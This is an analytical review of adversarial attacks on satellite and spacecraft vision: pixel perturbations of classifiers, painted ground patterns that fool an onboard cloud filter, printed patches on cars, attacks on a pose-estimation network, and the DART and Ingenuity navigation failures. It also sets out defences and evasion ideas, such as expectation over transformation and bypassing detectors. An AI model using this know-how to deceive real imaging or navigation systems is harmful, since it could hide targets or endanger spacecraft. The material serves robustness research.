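Small pixel changes may be harder to discover than a substituted picture. Czaja and colleagues point out that satellite pictures carry their location and go through quality control. A substitute must also match the day's shadows, weather and vegetation, while an adversarial example keeps all these details from the original. To a later investigator, the attack would look like an ordinary classifier error on a genuine picture.

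Small changes are useful to an attacker mainly when people or programs check that a picture is genuine but leave the classifier to decide what it shows. Anyone who looks at an altered picture of an aircraft will still see the aircraft, because the attack fools only the software. If nobody looks, a crude forgery may work just as well. And if the original file survives, comparing it with the altered one will expose a small change as surely as a large one.

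An attack that transfers between models doesn't require the attacker to know the customer's model, but neither does replacing the picture. An attacker who relies on transfer also gets no feedback, so they can't tell whether the success rate will be nearer 12% or 99%. Compression and resizing later in the processing chain may also weaken the pattern.

The research is useful even if nobody mounts such an attack, because it tests for the worst result a small change can cause. Fu and colleagues present their work partly as a way to assess robustness. But natural disturbances are very unlikely to line up with the gradient across 53,248 inputs, so a high attack success rate is a poor measure of everyday accuracy.

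This evidence suggests that a change of camera is a greater risk to an onboard cloud filter than altered pixels are. Altered pixels are more of a concern for a ground service that buys images through several intermediaries and classifies them with little human review. Attackers who can't reach the image file would have to alter the scene itself.

### Adversarial training

The best-established defence is to include attacked pictures in the training. For each batch, the computer runs an iterated attack against the current weights and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered pictures correctly. In symbols, it searches for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

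max J(x + δ, y; θ), where no input of δ is larger than ε

Adversarial training with ten attack steps per image takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. This training happens on the ground, and the finished network is no larger or slower, so the method suits satellites.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reviews four families of defences that change how a network is trained, and finds that all of them rely on adversarial training. These defences improve accuracy on attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. That is weak evidence that they would work on satellite pictures, which are usually larger and may have more bands. Su and colleagues, whose work Fu and colleagues cite, have developed a version of adversarial training for satellite and aerial scenes that also trains a network to reconstruct the picture.

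Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. In a hypothetical case where it lowers that accuracy from 95% to 87% and raises accuracy on attacked pictures from 0% to 45%, the network would give more correct answers overall only if attackers had altered more than about 15% of the pictures. An operator might accept the loss even if attackers altered fewer, because they would choose the pictures that matter most. Combining several robust networks can recover some of the lost accuracy, but a small spacecraft may lack the power to run them.

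This defence doesn't depend on secrecy, because the attacks used in training already have full access to the network's weights. Testers can also give an attacker the finished network. But the defence covers only the kind and size of change used in training. A network trained against changes of up to 16 out of 255 has no particular protection against a picture that is 60% fog.

### Cleaning and detection

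Input purification is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the classifier. Zhuang and colleagues tested two simple forms on UC Merced. The first was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The second dropped half of the pixels at random and rebuilt a smoother image from the rest.

| Cleaning step | Network | Attack | Success before cleaning | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
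| JPEG | ResNet50 | Iterated | 100% | 21.6% |
| JPEG | ResNet50 | Fog | 96.6% | 30.1% |
| Smoothing | DenseNet121 | Iterated | 100% | 23.8% |
| Smoothing | DenseNet121 | Fog | 96.5% | 68.3% |

After JPEG compression, ResNet50 kept 78% of its correct answers under the iterated attack, up from none. Smoothing helped much less against the fog, which is already smooth. The study doesn't report how much either step lowers accuracy on clean images.

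The researchers made all of these examples before cleaning them, so they did not test an attacker who knew about the cleaning. Such an attacker could account for it by using expectation over transformation, a method Czaja and colleagues describe, which searches for a perturbation that works on average across many random changes to the picture. The 78% therefore probably overstates how well the cleaning would work against an informed attacker.

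More elaborate cleaning uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. Fu and colleagues cite a version by Yu and colleagues for remote sensing. Diffusion models usually have to run many times for each picture, so this method would be easier to use in a data centre than on a small satellite.

A detector flags suspicious pictures without changing them. How well this works has depended heavily on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which Czaja and colleagues cite. Even against an uninformed attacker, most alarms will probably be false if altered pictures are as rare as faults in telemetry.

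Operators can also have the camera's computer attach a cryptographic signature to each picture. The customer can then detect any later change to the file, however small, without analysing its contents or making the classifier less accurate. This works whatever the attacker knows about the classifier, as long as the signing key stays secret. But legitimate steps such as compression also change the file, so whoever carries them out must check the old signature and add a new one. Signatures also can't reveal that somebody altered the ground itself before the picture was taken.

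## Can objects on the ground fool a satellite's classifier?

Patterned objects on the ground can probably fool a satellite's classifier if the pattern is large enough and its designer has a copy of the classifier. But the evidence so far comes from simulations and from cameras no more than about 120 metres above the ground. In the most successful field test, a printed sheet on a car's roof cut a detector's confidence by up to 80%. That sheet would cover only about a dozen pixels in an image from the sharpest commercial satellites.

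An attacker who puts a pattern on the ground doesn't need access to the satellite or the image file, but can't control how the pattern will look in the image the classifier receives.

### What the pattern has to survive

Printers and paints can produce only some colours. Sunlight and shadow change the pattern's brightness, haze lowers its contrast, and a slanted view distorts its shape. The camera's optics blur neighbouring points together, and its resolution limits how much detail remains.

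Designers prepare for this by optimising the pattern over many simulated conditions at once (expectation over transformation, the method that also helps attackers get past image cleaning). The computer pastes the current pattern P into a picture x, applies a random set of changes t, such as a new angle or brightness, and runs the classifier f. It then adjusts P to make the desired mistake more likely. Over many rounds it looks for the pattern with the lowest value of

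average over x and t of L(f(t(x, P))) + a × N(P) + b × V(P)

L is small when the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants. The penalty N grows as the colours move away from printable ones, and the penalty V grows as colours change more abruptly between neighbouring points. The weights a and b set how much each penalty counts.

The smoothness penalty V can make a pattern more effective as well as easier to print. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) simulated patterns on the ground around cars. The patterns reduced a detector's confidence by 33% without the penalty, by 81% with a moderate penalty, and by 47% with a very heavy one.

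A pattern that has to work in many situations is much weaker than one made for a single image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the difference in simulation, using a network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. On 24 overhead images, printable decals made for one image each caused the network to miss 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single decal made for all vehicles, heights and positions caused it to miss 3%.

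Someone attacking a satellite may have an advantage over someone attacking a drone, because orbits are predictable. Many Earth observation satellites also cross a given place at about the same local time on each visit. The attacker can therefore work out the viewing angle and the height of the Sun in advance, though not the weather.

### Making a clear scene look cloudy

In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Du, Law and colleagues designed a painted pattern to make the kind of cloud filter that flew on Φ-sat-1 discard clear pictures as cloudy, which would hide everything in them.

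They trained their own copy of the filter, CloudScout, on Sentinel-2 pictures, and it was right 95% of the time. Like the original, it used only three of Sentinel-2's 13 colour bands: blue, near infrared and coastal aerosol, which is at the violet end of the spectrum. An ordinary colour picture shows red, green and blue, so blue is the only band it shares with the filter. A pattern can therefore imitate cloud mainly in near infrared and coastal aerosol while matching the surrounding land in red and green.

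To keep the pattern realistic, the researchers measured 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer and calculated how bright each would be in all 13 bands. They required every point of the pattern to be a mixture of these paints. They optimised the pattern on 2,000 pictures that the filter had labelled clear and tested it on 400 others. They assumed the attacker knows the whole network, which is plausible because CloudScout's developers published its design and described its training data.

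| Limits on the pattern | Clear test pictures labelled cloudy |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 88% |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 81% |
| The same, camouflaged against hills | 72% |
| The same, camouflaged against desert | 63% |

The pattern covered less than 4% of each picture, yet the filter was meant to label a picture "cloudy" only when clouds covered more than 70% of it, so this is a serious weakness in the network. Du and colleagues didn't test an unoptimised pattern of the same size, so it is unclear how much better theirs works than a plain white square. They also didn't measure whether an analyst would overlook the camouflaged versions, though these look less conspicuous in their examples.

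Size is the main practical obstacle. The pattern was 100 pixels wide, and each pixel covered 20 metres, so it would be a 2 by 2 kilometre square on the ground. At roughly ten square metres per litre, one coat would take 400,000 litres of paint. Four squares of 1 by 1 kilometre have the same total area but fooled the filter on only 38% of pictures when close together and 13% when scattered. The researchers point out that airports and solar farms can be larger than 4 square kilometres, so a state could presumably build a pattern that large.

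The satellite pictures and the paint measurements were real, but the researchers added the pattern to the pictures digitally and simulated real lighting with random noise and changes in brightness. When converting the paint measurements, they multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight. This is questionable because the Sentinel-2 pictures they used record reflectance, which already corrects for sunlight. The pattern may therefore have the wrong relative brightness in different bands, and a real satellite might record it differently.

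The researchers tried three changes to the filter and designed a new pattern to fool each version. Widening the network's layers reduced the patterns' success rate from 81% to 62%, and adding layers reduced it to 75%. Giving the filter all 13 bands reduced it to 4%, probably because paints that resemble cloud in every band are hard to find.

This looks like an easy defence to add on a satellite that already records those bands. But the group's later test on Landsat 9 pictures suggests that an operator who added bands to stop an attacker might lose more clear pictures when the camera changes.

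The attack is also easier to detect than to prevent. A painted square doesn't move, so the filter would report cloud over the same place on repeated passes, even when weather satellites showed clear sky. Sending a few randomly chosen rejected images to the ground would also reveal the problem, if one of them showed the painted square.

### Printed patterns in front of real cameras

Largely the same team, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), did test printed patterns outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They trained a common detector, YOLOv3, to find cars in overhead pictures. They photographed a street from a tenth floor and a car park from a drone, and used those photographs to design the patterns. Then they printed the patterns, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the same two places again.

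In the table, "confidence" is the detector's score for whether a car is present, averaged over many video frames and compared with the score for frames without a pattern.

| Test | Camera height | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, street | 40 m | Sheet of 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof | Confidence 66–80% lower |
| Du and colleagues, street | 40 m | Three strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m around the car | Confidence 25–57% lower |
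| Du and colleagues, car park | 60 m | Sheet of 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof | Confidence 25–79% lower |
| Hartnett and colleagues, desert | Mostly 122 m | Squares of up to 1.2 × 1.2 m on a Jeep or on the ground | No visible effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues, scale models | Equivalent to 21–49 m | Decal on the vehicle | 0 of 21 attempts succeeded |

A drop in confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the detector's cut-off, usually 0.5. With the strips around it, one car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288, low enough to hide it. But where confidence fell by only 25%, a car that started at 0.9 would still score about 0.67, and the detector would report it.

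Du and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who had a copy of the detector and photographs of the exact place from the right height. They also didn't print any random patterns for comparison. In their simulations, random patterns lowered the detector's confidence by 22% to 51%, so some of the drop in the outdoor tests may have come from just covering the roof.

Woo and Lee's simulations gave a similar result. Their detector's average precision was 56% on unaltered images, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 4% to 6% with an optimised one. The drop caused by the random pattern was therefore about 70% as large as the drop caused by the optimised one.

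Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, got a very different result. They had a drone follow a Jeep around a desert property in California and recorded 22 videos. Their patterns were meant to make detectors report objects that weren't there and miss real ones nearby, but they found no frame in which this happened.

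The researchers suspect that the patterns failed because their scale was wrong. They had designed some patterns on satellite pictures with 30-centimetre pixels, where a pattern 160 pixels wide corresponds to 48 metres on the ground. The printed version was 1.2 metres wide, 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove its effect. Printing probably didn't ruin the patterns, since the printed versions still caused false detections when the researchers photographed them close up with a phone. The patterns also worked on the desert pictures when added digitally.

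Only one of the trial's patterns had been optimised over a range of sizes, and it did no better than the others. None had been optimised for different angles or lighting. The trial shows how easily an attack fails outside the conditions it was designed for, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker who prepares for one particular site would fail. Someone targeting a commercial satellite could prepare by buying its earlier pictures of the site.

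The newest physical test, by Shrestha and colleagues, is too small to settle whether such attacks work. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances chosen to mimic a drone's view of real vehicles. All 21 attempts within the intended range of heights failed. But an attack with a 12.1% success rate, the simulated rate they use for comparison, would fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. They warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

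Their simulations are more informative because the researchers compared each optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size. Against four object detectors, the optimised decals raised the success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. They did better against some networks that mark vehicle pixels, but against the one studied most closely, success depended heavily on the camera's height. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. It also weakened as the camera moved to the side and never succeeded at more than 60 degrees from vertical.

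Woo and Lee's table of physical results should not count as another field trial, because it cites the 2021 car study and repeats that study's scores and numbers of video frames. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as independent evidence that attacks get weaker outdoors.

It is particularly uncertain how well patterns placed around a target work. In the 2021 study, the strips did better than the roof sheet in simulation but worse outdoors, perhaps because they have to line up with the car. But Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) say in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* that their patterns work in real scenes and against several detectors without covering the target.

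None of these trials used a satellite. A satellite takes pictures through the whole atmosphere from hundreds of kilometres away, usually with much larger pixels. Du and colleagues conclude that printed patterns threaten the analysis of satellite pictures, but they tested the patterns with a camera on a tenth floor, so their results can't establish that.

### The resolution limit

A pixel records the average light from the ground it covers. Suppose somebody lays a white square, 3 by 3 metres, on dark ground. The square reflects 90% of the light and the ground 20%. If the satellite's pixels are 10 metres wide and the square lies within one of them, it fills 9% of that pixel, which records 0.09 × 90% + 0.91 × 20% = 26.3% instead of 20%. A pattern printed on the square would not be visible in the image, because the whole square only slightly changes one pixel. With 30-centimetre pixels, the same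 square covers 10 × 10 pixels, enough for a coarse pattern.

| Pixel size | Example | Pixels covered by a 3 m square | Width of a 10 × 10-pixel pattern | Width of a 100 × 100-pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Pictures in the cloud-filter study | 0.02 | 200 m | 2 km |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2's sharpest bands | 0.09 | 100 m | 1 km |
| 4.75 m | Φsat-2 | 0.40 | 48 m | 475 m |
| 0.3 m | Sharp commercial satellites | 100 | 3 m | 30 m |

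Even 10 × 10 pixels may be too few for an attack to work. Shrestha and colleagues designed their 2-metre decal for 5.6-centimetre pixels, so it was about 36 pixels wide. Pixel size grows in proportion to height, so at 63 metres, where the attack had almost stopped working, the pixels can't have been larger than about 19 centimetres, and the decal was still about 10 pixels wide or more. In images from a satellite with 30-centimetre pixels, the decal would be less than 7 pixels wide. The car-roof sheet from the 2021 study would cover about 4 × 3 pixels, and the strips would be narrower than one pixel. A pattern designed for such coarse images might do better, but it could contain very little detail.

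Cars are therefore poor candidates for this attack, even in images from the sharpest satellites. Ships, large aircraft and the roofs of big buildings offer more space. The 50-metre squares that Czaja and colleagues pasted into satellite scenes would fit on the roof of a large warehouse.

Satellites with 10-metre pixels are vulnerable mainly to people who control a lot of land, since a pattern of 10 × 10 pixels covers a hectare. The most attractive target for such people is probably an onboard filter that makes one decision about an entire picture. In the cloud-filter study, 4 square kilometres of paint would hide a scene of about 105 square kilometres.

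Radar satellites illuminate the ground with radio waves, so a pattern of coloured paint wouldn't show up in their images. The usual proposal is to surround the target with metal corner reflectors, which send a strong echo back to the radar. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), a study that simulates such an attack, nobody had yet demonstrated one physically.

### Ordinary camouflage and decoys

People were hiding vehicles under nets and building dummy aircraft long before neural networks existed. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an adversarial pattern is most interesting if it beats these cheaper methods. Neither they nor Du and colleagues made that comparison outdoors.

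A tarpaulin over a car works at any resolution and against any classifier, and it hides the car from human analysts too. A full-size dummy aircraft covers as many pixels as a real one. By contrast, a pattern painted to fool a particular network may stop working if the operator retrains that network. Someone who only needs to hide from optical satellites for a short time can use natural cloud cover at no cost.

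Adversarial patterns could still have an advantage when the target has to stay in use, since a car can drive with a patterned sheet on its roof but not under a tarpaulin. They might also suit an attacker who wants to avoid attention. An analyst who sees a net over an airfield can tell that somebody is hiding something, whereas a camouflaged pattern in a field might prevent the picture from reaching the analyst.

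In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) consider physical changes to a target the main way to mislead AI on a spacecraft. They criticise SPARTA, a widely used catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, for overlooking such changes. Their demonstrations used simulated spacecraft, and they report no such attack on an operational satellite. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

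## How do spacecraft that navigate by camera fail, and can they be deceived?

Spacecraft that navigate by camera tend to fail when the scene no longer looks the way their designers assumed and the software keeps steering by a wrong position estimate. Researchers have also deceived such systems, but only in simulation and in a laboratory, and with a copy of the vision network. To do this in orbit, an attacker would first need access to the camera's images or to the satellite being photographed.

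### From picture to thruster

Suppose a spacecraft is closing in on a satellite that it has to repair. In one common design, a neural network marks known points of the satellite, such as the corners of a solar panel, in each camera picture. A solver then looks for the orientation R and position t at which the satellite's known shape best fits those marks, by minimising

Σ ‖uᵢ − π(R Xᵢ + t)‖²

Here Xᵢ is the position of a point on the satellite, uᵢ is the pixel where the network found it, and π converts a position in space into a position in the image. Other networks output the pose directly, without this geometric step.

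A small measurement error in the image causes a larger error in estimated distance when the target is farther away. If the camera's focal length is 640 pixels, a satellite 3 metres wide spans 32 pixels at 60 metres and 192 pixels at 10 metres. Misjudging the width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.9 metres at the longer range and 5 centimetres at the shorter one.

The pose then goes to a navigation filter, usually a form of Kalman filter. It predicts the new position from the last one and the known motion, then corrects the prediction:

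new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each measurement counts. With a gain of 0.1, one picture that is wrong by 10 metres shifts the estimate by only 1 metre, and each accurate picture afterwards removes a tenth of the remaining error. But if every picture is wrong by 10 metres in the same direction, the estimate is off by 6.5 metres after ten pictures and 8.8 metres after twenty. A filter can also reject measurements that are far from its prediction, though an error that grows slowly may pass this check.

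Guidance software compares the estimate with the planned path and fires the thrusters to correct any difference. If the estimate is wrong, the thrusters push the spacecraft off a path it was following correctly.

### DART's collision in 2005

In April 2005, DART, an experimental NASA spacecraft, struck a small satellite, MUBLCOM, while trying to approach it without help from the ground. DART ran conventional software with no trained neural network. (A later NASA mission of the same name hit an asteroid on purpose.)

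According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the trouble began with a GPS receiver whose velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Whenever the estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the GPS readings. Each restart reintroduced the wrong velocity, so the estimate drifted again and the software restarted about once every three minutes. Over three minutes, an uncorrected velocity error of 0.6 metres per second produces a position error of 108 metres.

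A higher gain would have ended the cycle. Engineers had lowered the gain late in development to improve simulation results, then launched under schedule pressure without testing the change properly. The simulations couldn't reveal the danger because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

At close range, DART was to rely on a video sensor that measured laser light reflected from MUBLCOM. At first the sensor gave only the satellite's direction, and it would add the distance once DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on its measurements of direction grew more accurate but it had no accurate measurement of distance, so it steered straight at MUBLCOM.

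DART's collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before the impact but used the same navigation data. When DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. Operators had noticed that DART was using too much fuel, but it could not receive commands. Both spacecraft stayed in orbit, and MUBLCOM resumed operating.

### Ingenuity's last flight in 2024

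NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated by camera, also with conventional software. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how it picked out visual features on the ground and tracked them from one picture to the next. A Kalman filter combined the result with data from motion sensors and an altimeter. Ingenuity's designers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had planned up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground.

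The 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 seconds after take-off, just after the descent began, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter most likely came down moving sideways fast, hit the slope of a ripple and tilted so quickly that all four rotor blades snapped.

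SpaceNews reported that the navigation system started having trouble before the crash, on Flight 70, and that the same problem forced an emergency landing on Flight 71. The helicopter made that landing with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit. The engineers can't rule out that unseen damage from Flight 71 contributed to the crash.

Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, named steep slopes as another possible factor besides bland ground. The software calculated motion on the assumption that the ground was flat. The navigation method in *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), intended for a proposed larger helicopter, drops that assumption because heights in the canyon system Valles Marineris can vary by as much as 8,000 metres over short distances.

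### What trained networks have in common with them

Ingenuity's last flights are an example of distribution shift in software that was not trained on data. A network trained on pebbly ground would probably have struggled over the ripples too. It might also have given less warning than a feature tracker, which can report when it has too few features, because a network that outputs a pose directly will output one even for an image of empty sky.

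Networks that mark points can report low confidence, and the solver can check how well the points fit together. But Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay (2026) warn in *DOPER* that points can fit a wrong pose well, for example when a symmetrical object looks the same from two sides. They therefore don't treat the points their network found as correct answers when they retrain it on single real pictures.

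DART's engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not what would happen if it worked badly. A pose network in harsh light fails in the second way, because it keeps delivering answers on time even when they are wrong. Training pictures that are cleaner than anything the camera will record also have the same flaw as DART's simulated GPS receiver.

After the collision, NASA's investigators recommended that collision avoidance have a sensor completely independent of the main navigation sensors. By the same logic, runtime assurance that gets the spacecraft's position from the pose network can't protect the spacecraft from that network's errors. A second network would help only if it didn't make the same errors, which is doubtful if it was trained on the same images.

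DART is also a warning for engineers who choose a low gain because they expect a network to make mistakes. A low gain protects the estimate from single bad pictures, but if the estimate is wrong, good pictures take longer to correct it.

### The gap between synthetic and real pictures

Close-up pictures of satellites in orbit are scarce, so developers train pose networks mainly on computer-generated ones. The SPEED+ benchmark measures how much accuracy networks trained this way lose on photographs. It contains 59,960 synthetic pictures of the Swedish-led PRISMA mission's Tango satellite and 9,531 photographs of a mock-up at Stanford University, according to *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022). The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs imitate soft light reflected from the Earth, and the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs imitate direct sunlight.

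According to *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024), the photographs differ from the synthetic pictures mainly in lighting and in the satellite's surface texture, and the sunlamp set is the hardest because direct light overexposes parts of the picture.

The benchmark's score adds the position error, divided by the distance, to the rotation error in radians:

score = ‖t̂ − t‖ / ‖t‖ + rotation error

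Lower scores are better, and an estimate that is 10 centimetres and 1° off at a distance of 10 metres scores 0.01 + 0.017 = 0.027. The test facility's calibration limits how small an error the score can measure. *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022) puts that limit at 0.169° and about 2.2 millimetres per metre of distance.

In ESA and Stanford's 2021 competition, the team lava1302 won on the photographs lit by a sunlamp, but another team won on those lit by lightboxes. On the lightbox photographs, lava1302's average rotation error was 0.116 radians, or 6.7°, according to figures in *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022).

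Errors have since fallen considerably. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) report average rotation errors of 1.17° on lightbox photographs and 1.56° on sunlamp photographs. The previous best figures they know of were 1.75° and 2.66°. They trained their network for this task using only synthetic images.

Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, tested which choices had narrowed the gap. Three that helped were random changes to the training pictures, a newer type of network called a vision transformer, and transfer learning (starting from a network already trained on other pictures). Church and Nikolian took transfer learning further by starting from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. Accuracy was still improving when they increased the model's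 size from 300 million to 840 million weights.

Their most accurate set-up, which produced the 1.17° and 1.56° figures, needs a lot of computation because three networks each process four rotated copies of the picture. On a small Nvidia computer from a family that has flown in orbit, one pass through a network took 134 milliseconds, and the board drew 32 watts. If the twelve passes ran one after another, each estimate would take 1.6 seconds, during which a spacecraft approaching at 1 metre per second would cover 1.6 metres.

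An average error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. An average of 1.17° over 6,740 photographs could include as many as 43 estimates that are wrong by 180°. A filter could reject one of these in the middle of an approach, but would have trouble if it were the first estimate.

Another method is to adapt the network to real pictures. In their 2022 study, the developers of SPNv2, an earlier Stanford network, refined it on unlabelled photographs from the new conditions, as an operator might do once a spacecraft has its target in view. Hadfield and colleagues mix real pictures that have only outlines and rough orientations with synthetic ones that have exact labels. The real pictures help the network recognise the object, and the synthetic ones keep its geometry accurate. Both methods need pictures of the real target before the network is fit to guide the approach.

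A filter can correct some of the remaining error. *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* (2022) combined SPNv2 with a filter that re-estimates the uncertainty of its own prediction at every step, so it can give new measurements more weight when the prediction is poor. The researchers tested it on SHIRT, a set of image sequences from two simulated approaches. Once the filter had settled, position errors were below 10 centimetres and orientation errors were around a degree, on both synthetic images and photographs.

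These results come from easier conditions than some missions will face. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) notes that SPEED+'s creators removed images with severe overexposure and glare, and that SHIRT has no sequences in direct sunlight. Both datasets show only one satellite, which has a fairly simple shape. A spacecraft on approach can't leave out images with glare, and it may take several in a row, which is when a filter helps least.

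### An attack on a pose network

Wang, Aouf and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, and ESA studied deliberate deception in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023). They knew of no earlier work on adversarial attacks against spacecraft pose estimation. They simulated 13 approaches to the satellite Jason-1, each from 60 metres to 10, with 2,500 pictures per approach. Their network outputs three numbers for position and six for orientation. On the 20% of pictures held back for testing, its average errors were 0.49 metres in position and 0.68° in orientation.

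The researchers attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step gradient attack that also works on image classifiers. The attacker needs the network's weights and, in this version, the correct pose. To test how the errors would affect an approach, the researchers steered a simulated spacecraft by the network's estimates and altered several pictures in a row. An attack succeeded if the spacecraft failed to stop within 1 metre of a point 10 metres from the satellite, so a successful attack did not necessarily cause a collision.

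| Largest change to a pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | On a scale of 0 to 255 | Misses with 15 altered pictures | Misses with 20 altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The trials in each row differ in how far the spacecraft was from the satellite when the attack began. Attacks that began within 30 metres generally needed fewer altered pictures, presumably because the spacecraft had less time to recover.

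Anyone looking at the pictures would notice the changes made at the two strongest settings. At 0.05, the change is comparable to those in the classifier studies, and the attack still worked in most of the 20-picture trials. Oddly, it worked better than an attack twice as strong, but this may be chance because each trial has only one recorded outcome.

The simulated steering makes these results hard to apply to a real spacecraft. It has no filter to damp wrong estimates. As published, its formula also sets the spacecraft's new position to the estimated position minus 1 metre, so an estimate wrong by 5 metres would move the simulated spacecraft by 5 metres at once. A real spacecraft could not jump like this because it has momentum and weak thrusters. The test shows that a run of altered pictures can disturb the pose enough to matter, but not how many pictures an attacker would need against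 a complete navigation system.

### A detector built on explanations

Wang and colleagues then built a detector that examines how the network reached its answer. It uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the numbers that went into it. For each output, they add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction:

output − average output = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Calculating a value for every pixel would take too long, so the researchers calculated values for 1,000 numbers in a late layer of the network instead. The network has nine outputs, so each picture yields nine sets of 1,000 values. A second network, an LSTM, processes the nine sets in turn and classifies the picture as altered or unaltered. In the university's account of the work, Quadir describes the LSTM as comparing successive images, but in the paper it processes the nine sets from a single image.

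The researchers trained the detector on 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked examples. On three new simulated approaches it was right about 99.21% of frames. They then photographed a model of Jason-1 at one ninth of its real size, retrained both networks on synthetic pictures of that model, and altered the photographs digitally. Accuracy was 96.29%, the 96.3% that the university reports. (The paper's results for the individual attack strengths average slightly higher, 99.5% and 97.8%, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

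The detector made no mistakes on the photographs at the three strongest settings. It classified 98.44% of frames correctly at 0.05 and 90.44% at 0.01. The faintest attack had caused no misses in simulation, but weak attacks disturbed the estimated position more on the photographs than on the synthetic pictures.

The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, but perfect accuracy at the three strongest settings implies that no unaltered photograph set off an alarm in those runs. If each frame not already under attack had a 20% chance of starting an eleven-frame attack, about 600 of the 2,250 photographs in each run were unaltered. Zero false alarms in 600 frames is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, which at one picture per second would be up to about 18 false alarms an hour. In real use nearly every frame would be unaltered, so most alarms could easily be false.

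The unaltered photographs were also easy cases. They came from one laboratory, and the researchers had replaced the background with black. Strong glare or an unfamiliar view might change the SHAP values as much as an attack does. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), a summary of the wider project, gives some evidence for this from a simulated Mars landing. Two detectors were right 96% and 98% of the time when an attack continued until touchdown. When a short attack pushed the lander into situations that the detectors hadn't been trained on, these figures fell to 90% and 93%.

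The tests didn't include an attacker who knows about the detector. The researchers trained and tested it on the same attack at the same strengths, and each attack aimed only to increase the pose error. An informed attacker could search for changes that increase the error while keeping the SHAP values ordinary. Informed attackers have bypassed detectors of altered images before, so the 96.3% result doesn't show that this detector would catch one.

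The detector also doesn't determine how the spacecraft should respond to an alarm, and ESA acknowledges that the project did not examine this thoroughly. A spacecraft 20 metres from a tumbling satellite can't ignore its camera unless it has another sensor, and backing away using the last trusted estimate is safe only if that estimate was accurate.

### How could an attacker reach a camera in orbit?

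Like the pixel attacks on classifiers, the attack in the paper requires access to the camera image on board the spacecraft. An attacker with full control of the computer could more simply change the pose estimate or the thruster commands.

Altered pictures make more sense for an attacker who controls only the camera, for example through malicious software from a supplier. They might also get past a safety monitor that would reject a dangerous command but accepts the position it receives. The attacker would still need a copy of the network, or an attack that transfers to it, and would have to keep preparing new changes as the view changed.

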